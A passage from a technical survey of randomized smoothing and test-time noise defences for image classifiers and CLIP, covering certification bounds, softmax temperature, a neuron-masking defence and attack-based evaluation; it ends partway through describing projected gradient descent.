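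A variant that requires more computation avoids this problem by estimating each calibration input's approval probability from up to 20,000 noise draws. With a denoiser in front of a vision transformer, this variant approved 38.9% of inputs at radius 0.75, compared with 59.8% for the ordinary certificate. It uses one batch of noise to choose the threshold and a fresh batch to check it, for the same reason that CERTIFY draws two samples.

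The proxy decision takes one forward pass, but the prediction still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total is 51 passes instead of 2,000, a 39-fold reduction. The variant with the fewest passes uses a single noisy copy for both the prediction and the approval, which makes the prediction random as well.

A defender who wants to approve more inputs can run the ordinary certificate on those the proxy rejects. At radius 0.14, this took 829 passes per input on average, 2.4 times fewer than running the ordinary certificate on every input. It approved 72.35% of inputs, 2.29 points more than the ordinary certificate alone. The extra inputs are those that the proxy approved and the ordinary certificate did not, so their share equals the measured rate in the table. Because the combined system still approves these inputs, it has only the average guarantee.

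The 5% limit is on false approvals as a share of all inputs, not of approved inputs. At radius 0.5 the proxy approves 29% of inputs, so the guarantee alone would allow about one in six approvals to be false. The measured rate is far lower, but not guaranteed. The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set can exceed it slightly.

Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness, filtering large volumes of content, and deciding which requests to a model need a certificate that takes a lot of computation. In each case, the operator handles many inputs and can tolerate a known share of mistakes. If the kind of input changes over time, the operator must recalibrate on recent examples.

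The method is unsuitable when one particular decision has to be safe. The guarantee assumes that clean inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set and that the attacker only perturbs them. An attacker who can choose which images to submit could concentrate on a class where false approvals are common, and the 5% limit would no longer apply.

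## Setting the softmax temperature

The temperature τ can change a prediction only if the defender averages probabilities and the model predicts different classes for different noisy copies of the image. Voting does not use τ, and logit averaging applies it after averaging, which cannot change the top class. If the model predicts the same class for every copy, all three rules return that class at every τ. With an existing model and small noise, this happens for most images, so τ affects few predictions. Predictions differ between copies more often under attack or with the large noise of the certified defence.

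Under logit averaging, τ affects only the confidence that the classifier outputs. If the averaged logits of two classes differ by 1, the leading class gets a probability of 73% at τ = 1 and 98% at τ = 0.25. A later stage that requires more than 90% confidence would accept only the second. Kulkarni and Weng varied τ in a defence that averages logits, so τ could affect their results only through the steps after the averaging or through the attacker's gradients, which can vanish at low τ.

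The effect of τ depends on the scale of the logits. If one network's logits are ten times as large as another's, it needs ten times the τ to produce the same probabilities. A value that works well for one network may therefore not suit another, and τ = 1 is not a neutral setting.

### The two limits of probability averaging

As τ falls towards zero, each copy's softmax output turns into a single vote, so probability averaging becomes voting.

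As τ grows, the exponents z/τ become small, and exp(u) is close to 1 + u for small u. With K classes, the softmax of one copy becomes

softmaxₖ(z/τ) ≈ 1/K + (zₖ − m)/(Kτ)

where m is the mean of that copy's K logits. Averaging over the copies replaces zₖ with the averaged logit z̄ₖ and m with its own average, which is the same for every class. All the scores approach 1/K, but the highest one belongs to the class with the highest averaged logit. At large τ, probability averaging therefore picks the same class as logit averaging.

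With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. Suppose the first class's logit minus the second's is +0.5, +0.5 and −3 on three copies. The first class gets 67% of the votes. Its scores under the other two rules are as follows.

| τ | Probability averaging | Logit averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
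| 10 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

When the probabilities are averaged, the predicted class switches from the first to the second as τ rises above about 0.46, because the one copy that strongly favours the second class then outweighs the two that mildly favour the first.

Even when the two limits, voting and logit averaging, predict the same class for an image, an intermediate τ can predict a different one. Take five copies with logit differences of +0.1, +0.1, −2, −2 and +10. The first class wins the vote by three to two and has the higher average logit, but at τ = 1 its mean probability is only 0.46, so the second class wins.

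The choice of rule may matter little in practice. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth et al., 2021) compared the three rules, but for combining the networks in an ensemble rather than noisy copies. With ordinary noise training, the average certified radius was 0.541 for averaged logits, 0.540 for averaged probabilities and 0.529 for votes. With a training method that rewards consistent outputs under noise, the figures were 0.583, 0.584 and 0.574.

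### Why averaged probabilities can be certified

The radius formula for votes also holds for averaged probabilities. For a given class, let h(z) be the softmax probability that the base classifier gives it on a noisy copy z, and let p(x) be the average of h over all noise draws around x. As with the votes in dual smoothing, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most 1/σ for each unit of distance that x moves. Salman and colleagues prove this in three steps.

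1. Move x in some direction u of length 1. The rate at which p changes is (1/σ) E[h(x + σX) (X·u)], where X is the noise measured in units of σ and E is the average over noise draws.
2. Find the h that makes this rate as large as possible for a given p. It must equal 1 on the draws with the largest X·u and 0 on the others, because shifting any weight to draws with a smaller X·u lowers the rate. The maximum rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian.
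3. Multiply by the slope of Φ⁻¹ at p, which is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The density cancels and leaves 1/σ.

The worst-case h in step 2 takes only the values 0 and 1, as a vote does, so allowing values in between doesn't make the worst case any worse. Zhai and colleagues therefore obtain the same radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), where pA and pB are now the two highest mean probabilities.

The certificate covers only the classifier that averages probabilities at the temperature τ used for certification, so it does not apply if the defender predicts with a different τ or by voting.

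### The cost of estimating an average

The Clopper–Pearson bound works on counts, so it doesn't apply when the classifier returns values such as 0.62 for the noisy copies. Averaged probabilities require a bound that holds for any values between 0 and 1, and two such bounds are in common use.

Hoeffding's inequality subtracts a fixed penalty from the observed mean:

√(ln(1/α)/(2n))

*It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) applies this bound to averaged probabilities, and notes that earlier work used both votes and averaged probabilities without explaining the difference. The penalty depends only on n and α, so it is no smaller when the noisy copies give nearly identical outputs.

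The empirical Bernstein inequality takes account of how much the outputs vary. If V is their sample variance, the penalty is

√(2V ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1))

The next table compares the penalties for n = 10,000 and α = 0.001.

| Outputs | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, 90% for the leading class (V = 0.09) | 0.0096 | 0.0186 | 0.0135 |
| Probabilities with V = 0.01 | not applicable | 0.0186 | 0.0057 |
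| All outputs equal to 1 (V = 0) | 0.0007 | 0.0186 | 0.0018 |

Clopper–Pearson is the tightest of the three bounds for votes. Averaged probabilities with a mean of 0.9 have a smaller penalty than votes with a 90% share only if their variance is below about 0.04. When the noisy copies are nearly unanimous, voting gives a larger certified radius, because the second term of the Bernstein penalty remains even at zero variance. With 10,000 copies, that term limits the radius for averaged probabilities to 2.92σ, compared with a limit of 3.20σ for votes.

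### Margin against variance

*The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice of τ as a trade-off between margin and variance. A low τ pushes each copy's probabilities towards 0 and 1. This gives the widest margin between classes but also high variance, because copies close to the decision boundary jump between the two extremes. A high τ reduces both the variance and the margin.

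The Gaussian Poincaré inequality limits the variance of a softmax probability under noise. If the logits change by at most L per unit of distance in the input, the variance is at most σ²L²/τ², so doubling τ cuts this limit to a quarter. The inequality shows the direction of the effect but is too loose to predict its size. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the output of a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network can change near an input. Their estimate for a network trained at σ = 1 was 3.8 per unit of distance. If σ is also 1 at prediction time, the variance limit is about 14, but a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25.

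To see how the two effects combine, suppose the first of two classes has a logit 5 higher than the second's on 90% of noisy copies and 0.5 lower on the other 10%. The table uses 10,000 copies, α = 0.001 and the Bernstein bound.

| τ | Mean probability | Variance | Penalty | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.0135 | 1.21σ |
| 0.3 | 0.916 | 0.064 | 0.0116 | 1.31σ |
| 1 | 0.932 | 0.034 | 0.0090 | 1.42σ |
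| 5 | 0.705 | 0.006 | 0.0048 | 0.53σ |

An intermediate τ gives the largest radius here, mostly because it raises the mean. Of the 0.21σ gained between the first row and τ = 1, about 0.18σ comes from the higher mean and 0.03σ from the smaller penalty due to lower variance. The mean rises because, when a noisy copy favours another class with low confidence, a vote gives the first class zero, whereas the softmax at τ = 1 still gives it a probability of 0.38.

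The effect reverses when the base classifier is more confident on the minority of copies. If it favours the first class by 0.5 on 90% of copies and the second by 5 on the other 10%, voting still gives the first class a share of 0.9, but at τ = 1 its mean probability falls to 0.56. Before any penalty, the radius drops from 1.28σ to 0.15σ. The best τ therefore depends on how confident the base classifier tends to be when it misclassifies a noisy copy.

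### Choosing τ for each image

The procedure of Delattre, Araujo and colleagues selects τ separately for each image. It also selects one of three functions for turning logits into probabilities: softmax, hardmax or sparsemax. Hardmax puts all the probability on the top class, so averaging its outputs is the same as voting. Sparsemax returns the list of probabilities closest to the logits in Euclidean distance, and often gives unlikely classes exactly zero. With two classes whose logits differ by Δ, it gives the leading class a probability of 1/2 + Δ/(2τ), capped at 1.

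1. Run the base classifier on a small sample of n₀ noisy copies and store the logits.
2. For each map and each of 50 temperatures between 0.01 and 50, compute the mean probabilities, subtract or add the Bernstein penalty, and work out the radius.
3. Keep the map and τ with the largest radius.
4. Run the base classifier on n fresh copies and compute the final radius with that map and τ.

The first sample must be separate from the one used for certification, as in CERTIFY, or the procedure would favour values of τ that looked good by chance. Trying many temperatures takes no extra forward passes, because τ acts on logits already stored. Choosing τ this way raised the time to certify an image from 7.10 to 7.11 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 6.46 to 7.03 seconds on ImageNet.

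Step 2 gives too much weight to low variance because it uses the Bernstein penalty for n₀ copies, which is much larger than the final one. Using the penalty for n copies instead would match the choice to the final bound.

Delattre and colleagues tested the procedure on the denoiser and classifier of Carlini and colleagues, with 100,000 copies on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet. The table gives the certified accuracy, in per cent, at each radius for the best of σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

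| Dataset and radius | Votes | Chosen map and τ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 | 86.72 | 88.49 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 58.25 | 60.22 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 29.91 | 32.35 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 69.57 | 69.84 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 51.55 | 53.85 |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 36.04 | 36.04 |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 25.53 | 27.43 |

The gains are larger at high noise. For CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, certified accuracy rises by 2 points at σ = 0.25, by 5 points at σ = 0.5 and by 10 points (from 33.08% to 43.19%) at σ = 1. Most of this improvement has no practical value at that radius, because σ = 0.25 still certifies far more images.

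### How much of the gain comes from τ

The procedure differs from ordinary certification in its output map, which includes τ, in its statistical bound, and probably in its radius formula. Ordinary certification uses the short formula σΦ⁻¹(pA), which gives no radius unless the leading class has more than half of the total probability. The full formula only requires the leading class to be ahead of the runner-up. If the two highest mean probabilities are 0.45 and 0.20, the full formula gives a radius of 0.36σ, while the short one gives none.

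The paper states that it computed certified accuracies with the full formula, but the figures for votes look like they came from the short formula. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, votes certify 74.11% of images at radius 0, close to the 73.5% that Sun and colleagues found for the same kind of model. The new procedure certifies 79.79%, and much of that increase could easily come from certifying images whose leading class lacks a majority.

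An appendix to the paper shows how much the choice of formula affects the radius on a set of ImageNet images, with the same bound in both columns. The printed values are too large to be radii under that bound. They match the formulas with the factor of σ/2 left out, so the table below multiplies them by σ/2.

| σ | Short formula | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
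| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.17 |

At σ = 0.25 the formulas agree, so any gain should come from the output map, τ and the bound. On ImageNet at that σ, the procedure raised certified accuracy by only 0.8 points at radius 0 and 0.3 points at radius 0.5. At σ = 0.5, where the full formula doubles the radius in the table, the gains were 3.8 points at radius 0 and 2.3 points at radius 1.0. This suggests that the formula contributed more than τ did on ImageNet. The comparison is less informative for CIFAR-10, because its small images become hard to classify at a lower σ than ImageNet images do.

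The paper's ablation study, which tests parts of the method separately, can't settle the question. It compares the Bernstein and Hoeffding bounds on 1,000 ImageNet images, but it compares maps and temperatures on only one image. On that image, softmax and sparsemax reached larger radii than hardmax at some temperatures. But the study used the Bernstein bound for all three, even though Clopper–Pearson is tighter for votes. It didn't test voting with the full formula and a suitable Clopper–Pearson bound. A defender can run that test on stored logits without further forward passes.

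### Two gaps in the guarantee

The first gap is in the statistical guarantee. The full formula needs a lower bound for the leading class and an upper bound for the runner-up. The published algorithm allows each bound to fail with probability α, so the certificate can fail with a probability of 2α or more. One solution is to let the first sample pick the leading class and to use α/2 for each bound. At V = 0.09 and n = 10,000, this increases the Bernstein penalty from 0.0135 to 0.0142, so it would reduce the reported gain only slightly.

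The second gap is more serious. The procedure may choose a different τ at x + δ, and the certificate for x doesn't cover that case. Choosing σ separately for each input causes a similar problem.

Suppose class A has the higher logit by a tiny margin on two thirds of the noisy copies, and class B has the higher logit by a huge margin on the other third. Voting gives A a share of 2/3. If τ is far above the tiny margin and far below the huge one, B gets a probability of about 1/2 on each copy in the first group and about 1 on each copy in the second, so its mean probability is about 2/3. Without sampling error, both classes therefore have a valid certificate with a radius of about 0.43σ, each at a different τ. The procedure chooses the τ that gives the larger radius, so a tiny perturbation can change that choice and the predicted class.

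Such conflicts may be rare on real images, but a certificate has to rule them out. The simplest remedy is to choose one map and one τ for each σ on a separate set of images, then apply that choice to every input. The radius then holds for the classifier the defender runs, although the gain in certified accuracy would probably be smaller than the published gain.

### Follow-up work

In their 2025 paper, Delattre and colleagues keep the full formula but return to votes for their certificates. Because they have to bound several classes, they divide α by the number of classes. On ImageNet, this leaves a thousandth of α for each class, which loosens the bounds. Their class partitioning method tightens them in three steps.

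1. Draw 100 noisy copies and identify the leading class and the runner-up.
2. Merge the remaining classes into one group. If the group has more votes than the runner-up, split off classes until it no longer does.
3. Draw 10,000 fresh copies and bound each group's share, dividing α by the number of groups.

A merged group's share is at least as large as the share of any class in it, so an upper bound on the group's share also holds for each of those classes. On ImageNet the method usually needed three to five groups. It takes no extra forward passes, which suggests that a defender can benefit from the full formula without tuning τ.

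They also argue, with a counterexample, that Voráček and others were wrong to split α into just two halves. The objection holds if the same copies are used both to pick the leading class and to bound its share. If a separate sample is used to pick the leading class, two halves are enough, because the true runner-up is one particular class and the highest of the upper bounds can be too low only if that class's own bound fails. By this argument, even dividing α by the number of groups is more cautious than necessary.

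The second part of the 2025 paper covers a benefit of high τ that the standard radius formula doesn't account for. The formula allows for a base classifier whose output jumps from 0 to 1, but a softmax output at high τ changes gradually. If the defender knows the maximum rate of change, they can prove a larger radius. For ordinary networks, nobody can compute a useful upper bound on that rate. On a 110-layer network trained at σ = 0.5, the estimated rate near an input was 19, but the upper bound obtained by multiplying the layers' individual bounds was 9.7 billion. The larger radii the paper reports for this approach are therefore estimates, not certificates.

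The idea does work for networks designed to have a known limit. Delattre and colleagues (2023) combined that limit with the effect of smoothing and obtained radii up to 26% larger than either gives alone. For one such CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 27% using the network's own limit alone, 28% using smoothing alone and 39% using both. All three figures use a simpler radius, proportional to the difference between the two highest scores.

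*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, also from 2025, varied τ with 100 copies and σ = 0.5. As τ rose, the paper's new estimates and the standard ones became more alike. One would expect this when all outputs approach 1/K, and it doesn't show that a high τ gives better certificates.

One of the new estimates subtracts the highest other probability from the leading class's probability on each copy, then bounds the average difference. Because it bounds only one quantity, it doesn't need to divide α among classes. At τ = 1 and with 100 copies, it raised the share of CIFAR-10 images with a certified difference of at least 0.5 from 15.7% to 17.3%. With 500 copies, the share rose only from 32.2% to 32.9%.

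A second estimate applies Φ⁻¹ to each copy's probabilities before averaging, but the theorem requires averaging first, so this estimate can overstate the radius. If half of the copies give the leading class a probability of 0.999 and the other half give it 0.6, the mean is 0.80 and Φ⁻¹ of the mean is 0.84, but averaging the two values of Φ⁻¹ gives 1.67. The paper replaces Φ⁻¹ with a truncated series that lies below it for probabilities above one half, but this can still overstate the radius. With the first two terms of the series, the average in this example is 0.92, which is still above 0.84.

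Voting with the short formula, which replaces pB with 1 − pA, is still the usual choice. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues described this replacement as a standard simplification.

### Temperature during training

Some training methods average softmax probabilities at a low τ, even though the finished classifier will count votes. These methods increase the certified radius directly, which requires calculating how the radius changes with each weight of the network. Vote counts are unsuitable for this because a tiny change in a weight usually changes no votes, whereas averaged probabilities change smoothly.

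Zhai and colleagues therefore train on the radius computed from averaged probabilities with τ = 1/16, then certify the trained network by voting. According to *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020), this low τ is mainly meant to narrow the gap between the classifier used in training and the one certified by voting. Zhai and colleagues found that lower values of τ gave better results. Very low values can make training unstable, which they avoided by applying the low τ only to the part of the training objective that rewards a larger radius.

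## A test-time defence in which all three settings were varied

Kulkarni and Weng use small-scale noise as one step of a larger defence for adversarially trained networks. The network first classifies noisy copies of the image to get a provisional answer, which determines which neurons the network may use for the final one. Kulkarni and Weng varied the noise scale σ, the number of samples n and the softmax temperature τ separately on one network, which few studies of uncertified smoothing have done.

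### Two passes through the network

The idea came from an analysis of attacks on five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. When an attack succeeded, the neurons in a late layer that were most important to the true class became a third less active on average, and those most important to the wrong class became a third more active. Other neurons hardly changed. Kulkarni and Weng reasoned that blocking this shift would make attacks harder.

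The defender first ranks the neurons of the second-to-last layer by their importance to each class. The leave-one-out ranking switches off one neuron at a time and measures how far a class's logit drops on training images of that class. The CLIP ranking compares each neuron's activity on the training images with how well CLIP matches those images to the class name. For 512 neurons, the leave-one-out ranking takes about 28 minutes and the CLIP ranking about 2. On CIFAR-10, the defender keeps the top 50 neurons for each class, out of 512 in a ResNet-18 or 640 in a larger WideResNet. On ImageNet, the defender keeps the top 750 out of 2,048 for each class.

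A prediction then goes as follows.

1. Run the network on n noisy copies, average the logits and compute provisional class probabilities:

   q = softmax(z̄/τ), where z̄ is the mean of the logits

2. Give each neuron a weight equal to the total provisional probability of the classes that keep it.
3. Run the network on the original image without noise, multiply the neurons' activations by these weights, and return the top class.

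If q gives nearly all the probability to "cat", the final pass uses only the 50 cat neurons. If q is 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, a neuron kept only for cat has a weight of 0.6, and a neuron kept for both classes has a weight of 1.

The defaults are n = 1, σ = ε/2 and τ = 0.01. With the usual CIFAR-10 limit of ε = 8/255, σ is 4/255, or about 0.016. Kulkarni and Weng call the first step randomized smoothing, but with one noisy copy there is nothing to average, so it is plain noise injection. A prediction takes n + 1 forward passes, or two by default.

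Noise this small cannot give a useful certificate, because even with 100,000 copies the certified ℓ2 radius would be at most 0.06. The certificate would also cover only a vote over noisy copies, but this defence takes its final answer from a masked pass on the original image.

### The three sweeps

Kulkarni and Weng ran the sweeps on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. With the default settings and the CLIP ranking, the defence lowers this network's clean accuracy from 85.71% to 85.11% and raises its robust accuracy from 52.45% to 53.36% under the strictest test.

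| Setting | Range | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ, with n = 1 | 1/255 to 16/255 | gain grows with σ | loss grows with σ |
| n, with σ = 4/255 | 1 to 16 | gain at every n | loss is smaller at small n |
| τ | 0.0001 to 10 | nearly flat up to 0.1, then falls | nearly flat up to 0.1, then falls |

**Noise scale.** The paper attributes part of the drop in clean accuracy to noise that changes the provisional class. Such changes probably also explain the gain in robust accuracy, because the provisional class is usually right on a clean image but wrong on a successfully attacked one, where changing it can help.

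A rough calculation shows that such noise can reverse only the few predictions already very close to the decision boundary. If the lead of one class over another changes linearly with the pixels and every pixel value has equal influence, an attack of 8/255 per value changes the lead 111 times as much as a typical noise draw with σ = 4/255. This is because the attacker's 3,072 small changes all add up, while the random ones mostly cancel. A larger σ can reverse predictions farther from the boundary, which corrects more errors but also introduces more.

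The effect of varying n, the number of copies, is harder to explain, and the paper gives no explanation. If random error were the only problem, adding copies would reduce it, bring the provisional class closer to the network's ordinary prediction, and shrink the clean loss.

A systematic shift in the logits could produce the opposite result. Where the network is curved, noise also changes the mean of the logits, and averaging doesn't remove that change. Suppose the correct class normally leads by 0.1, but under noise its lead has a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2. One noisy copy gives the correct class 40% of the time, but the average of 16 copies gives it only 16% of the time. More copies would lower clean accuracy overall if enough images were like this one.

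Chance is a weaker explanation, because if 200 of the 10,000 test images each had a 50% chance of being classified correctly under noise, accuracy would vary between runs by only about 0.07 points. Repeating the sweep with several seeds, and recording how often the provisional class is correct at each n, would show whether the shift is real.

**Temperature.** Because the defence averages logits, τ cannot change the provisional top class. It can only change the mask, by changing how much weight the neurons of other classes get. Kulkarni and Weng suggest that the provisional label may be wrong when the distribution is not sharp enough, but sharpening the distribution with τ would not change that label.

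If the top class's logit exceeds a single rival's by 1, the rival gets a probability of 0.005% at τ = 0.1 and 27% at τ = 1. Lowering τ below 0.1 makes little difference because one class already determines almost the whole mask for most images. At τ = 10, a class whose logit exceeds those of nine others by 5 gets a probability of only 15%. The mask is therefore nearly the same for every image, and each neuron's weight depends mainly on how many classes keep it. Neurons shared by several classes get too much weight and neurons that no class keeps drop out, which probably explains why clean accuracy falls too. The range of τ that makes little difference would shift for a network whose logits have a different scale.

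### Why neither part works alone

The strictest test combines nine attacks and counts an image as robust only if the defence classifies it correctly after every one. Three of the attacks target the complete defence:

- AutoAttack, a standard sequence of gradient attacks and one query-based attack
- RayS, which uses only the returned labels
- a gradient attack that averages over 20 noise draws

The other six are transferred attacks. Kulkarni and Weng computed these perturbations on the base classifier, without noise or masking, and then applied them to the complete defence.

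They tested the parts of the defence separately on an adversarially trained WideResNet for CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages.

| Noise in first pass | Mask | Clean | AutoAttack | Worst of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | none | 85.36 | 56.17 | 56.12 |
| yes | none | 84.93 | 56.19 | 56.14 |
| no | CLIP ranking | 85.09 | 59.00 | 56.12 |
| yes | CLIP ranking | 84.98 | 60.26 | 57.46 |
| no | leave-one-out | 85.33 | 58.59 | 56.12 |
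| yes | leave-one-out | 85.17 | 59.61 | 57.88 |
| yes | random neurons | 85.33 | 56.20 | 56.15 |

Masking alone raises accuracy under AutoAttack by two to three points but does not improve worst-case accuracy. The paper explains that a transferred perturbation that fools the base classifier also fools the first pass, which is noise-free and identical to the base classifier, so the mask keeps the neurons of the wrong class.

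Noise in the first pass sometimes restores the correct class, so the mask keeps the right neurons. It is unclear why noise alone doesn't improve robust accuracy if it can correct the provisional answer.

The likely explanation is that the strongest attack depends on the version of the defence. With noise but no mask, AutoAttack can target the noisy network directly and lowers its accuracy to 56.19%. With a mask but no noise, the transferred attacks are the strongest. With both, AutoAttack leaves 60.26% with the CLIP ranking, and the strongest transferred attack leaves 57.53%. The worst-case figure counts only images classified correctly under every attack, so it can't rise much until the defence resists both kinds.

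The separate attack results support this. Small noise can undo an attack that barely succeeded, but it does little against one that pushed the image further past the decision boundary. The version of AutoAttack used here stops once it finds a successful perturbation, so the altered image is often only just across the boundary. When Kulkarni and Weng transferred these perturbations to the complete defence with the leave-one-out ranking, accuracy was 2.9 points higher than on the base classifier. The difference was only 0.6 points for a transferred attack that returned the highest-loss perturbation it found.

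One figure in the ablation table must be wrong. The table lists a worst-case accuracy of 57.88% for the leave-one-out version, but the paper's detailed results give 57.32% for that version under one transferred attack, and worst-case accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under any of the nine attacks. If the detailed result is correct, the gain on this network is at most 1.2 points, not 1.76.

The gains on the other networks are also smaller in the worst case than under AutoAttack. The table gives the range across networks and both rankings, in percentage points.

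| Test set | Gain under AutoAttack | Gain in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 to 4.1 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.4 to 5.0 | 0.6 to 3.0 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 to 2.9 | 0.6 to 0.9 |

These gains are modest, but three earlier test-time defences gained at most 0.5 points on the CIFAR-10 networks where Kulkarni and Weng compared them. One of those defences also takes 46 times as long as a single forward pass.

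### The missing attack on the noisy first pass

Kulkarni and Weng compute all six transferred attacks on the noise-free base classifier, even though they add noise to protect the provisional label, which they identify as the weak point of their defence. An attacker who knew about the defence would instead look for a perturbation that makes the network misclassify most noisy copies of the input, then apply it to the complete defence.

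The ablation suggests that this could remove most of the gain. With n = 1, the version with noise and no mask is the first pass of the complete defence, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 56.19%. If the same perturbations produce a wrong provisional class in the complete defence, the mask will usually reinforce the mistake, and worst-case accuracy should fall to about 56%. Fresh noise would undo some of these attacks, so the attacker should maximise the average error over many noise draws instead of stopping at the first success.

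The three direct attacks had access to the whole defence, so they could in principle have found such perturbations, but they did worse than the transferred attacks. Against the WideResNet with the CLIP ranking, the attack that averages over noise left 61.41% accuracy, compared with 57.53% for the strongest transferred attack. An attack with more information should do at least as well, so this is a sign that the direct attacks were poorly optimised.

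The low temperature may be the reason. Kulkarni and Weng use a soft mask so that gradients can flow from the final answer back through the first pass. But at τ = 0.01, if the provisional class's logit is 1 higher than the next highest, the derivative of its probability with respect to that logit is only about 4 × 10⁻⁴². The attack then gets effectively no gradient through the mask, so it doesn't search for perturbations that change the mask. The attacker can avoid this by searching for the perturbation at τ = 1 and testing it at τ = 0.01.

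The paper reports several checks for misleading gradients on the ResNet-18 from the sweeps. An attack using only queries was weaker than AutoAttack, more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by less than a point, and raising ε to 32/255 brought accuracy close to zero. These results show that the gradients are useful, but the gradient through the final pass alone could produce all of these results, so they don't show that the attack can influence the provisional class.

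RayS was another weak direct attack. On the same ResNet-18, it reduced the base classifier's accuracy to 59.94% but left the complete defence at 85.00%, almost its clean accuracy. Perturbations that RayS had found on the base classifier reduced the complete defence's accuracy to 72.73%. RayS searches for the exact point where the label changes, so random outputs near the boundary may disrupt this search.

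No one seems to have independently evaluated this defence since it was published in 2024. Its worst-case gain of one or two points is best read as an upper limit until someone attacks the noisy first pass separately.

### Weak and strong noise in defences for CLIP

Several CLIP defences published since 2025 also add noise at prediction time without retraining the model. Their results depend strongly on the noise scale and on whether the model was adversarially trained.

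Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, tested noise alone on 16 datasets as a baseline. They changed each pixel value by a uniform random amount of up to 4/255, which has a standard deviation of about 2.3/255. Mean robust accuracy rose only from 2.70% to 3.86% at ε = 1/255 and stayed near zero at ε = 4/255. Under weak noise, CLIP's features moved less for attacked images than for clean ones, a pattern they call false stability. Their own defence therefore deliberately perturbs the image to push its features away from where the attack moved them, rather than relying on noise to remove the attack.

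*On the Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Tong et al., 2025) is more favourable, reporting that Gaussian noise alone greatly improves CLIP's performance. The noise scale can explain much of this disagreement. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) increased the noise step by step in *Beyond False Stability* and found that false stability reverses under strong noise, with the features of attacked images moving much further than those of clean images.

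The undefended CLIP model had a mean accuracy across eight datasets of 76.1% on clean images and 0.01% under an attack with ε = 4/255. Adding uniform noise of up to 48/255 to every image raised robust accuracy to 60.5%, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.12 raised it to 60.4%. The similar results are unsurprising, since the uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.11, close to the Gaussian noise's 0.12. The uniform noise lowered clean accuracy by more than ten points, to about 65.5%.

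On two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, stronger noise gave no clear improvement. This matches the ablation by Kulkarni and Weng, in which noise alone did not help an adversarially trained WideResNet. Malik and colleagues suggest that an attack on an ordinary model moves the image's features into a small, fragile region, and that strong noise can push them back out. They also suggest that adversarial training largely removes such regions. A noise scale that works on an ordinary model is therefore a poor guide for an adversarially trained one.

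To reduce the loss of clean accuracy, the defence is applied only when adding strong noise to one copy of the image moves its features by more than a threshold. This check takes one extra forward pass and leaves about 90% of clean images untouched. For uniform noise injection, it raised the average of clean and robust accuracy from 63.0% to 66.6%. The same check can control other defences. In the counterattack defence of Xing and colleagues, replacing the weak-noise check with the strong-noise one raised clean accuracy from 61.7% to 73.2%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 70%.

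The paper also reports a result similar to the puzzling n sweep. The defence of Tong et al. averages the features of noisy copies and moves the image's own features towards that average. When Malik and colleagues moved them all the way to the average of ten copies, using the same uniform noise of up to 48/255, clean accuracy was 63.0% and robust accuracy 58.9%, both lower than with a single noisy copy. A systematic shift in the features under noise would explain this, but the two results come from different procedures, so other differences may be responsible.

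Moving the features 1.4 times the distance to the average, and so past it, raised robust accuracy to 73.9% and lowered clean accuracy to 55.2%. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik and colleagues set this distance for each image according to how its features respond to noise, and also decide whether to correct the image at all. They report robust accuracy up to 46.5 points above the strongest competing defence.

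The evidence for these large gains is weaker than the evidence for Kulkarni and Weng's small gains, because the attacks on CLIP were computed on the undefended model. Malik and colleagues argue that this is realistic, since attackers often have the public model but don't know which defence is in use. Their argument supports the figures only for attackers who don't know the defence. Xing and colleagues describe how an attacker could include their counterattack in the gradient calculation, and accept that this may break the defence.

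## Measuring robust accuracy under attack

A weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is. Weak attacks are likely with smoothing because the noise added to the classifier's input also disturbs the attacker's calculations. For a fair test, evaluators attack the defence exactly as it is used, including the noise, and then check that a stronger attack would not lower robust accuracy much further.

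### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

Most tests are based on projected gradient descent (PGD). The tester picks a perturbation limit ε, a step size a and a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. The perturbation δ starts at zero or at a random point within the limit, and the attack then repeats three steps.

1. Calculate g, the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the pixel values. This takes a forward pass and a backward pass, which traces the loss back to the pixels.
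2. Move δ in the direction that increases the loss. Under an ℓ2 limit, add a·g/‖g‖. Under an ℓ∞ limit, add a to each entry where the gradient is positive and subtract a where it is negative.
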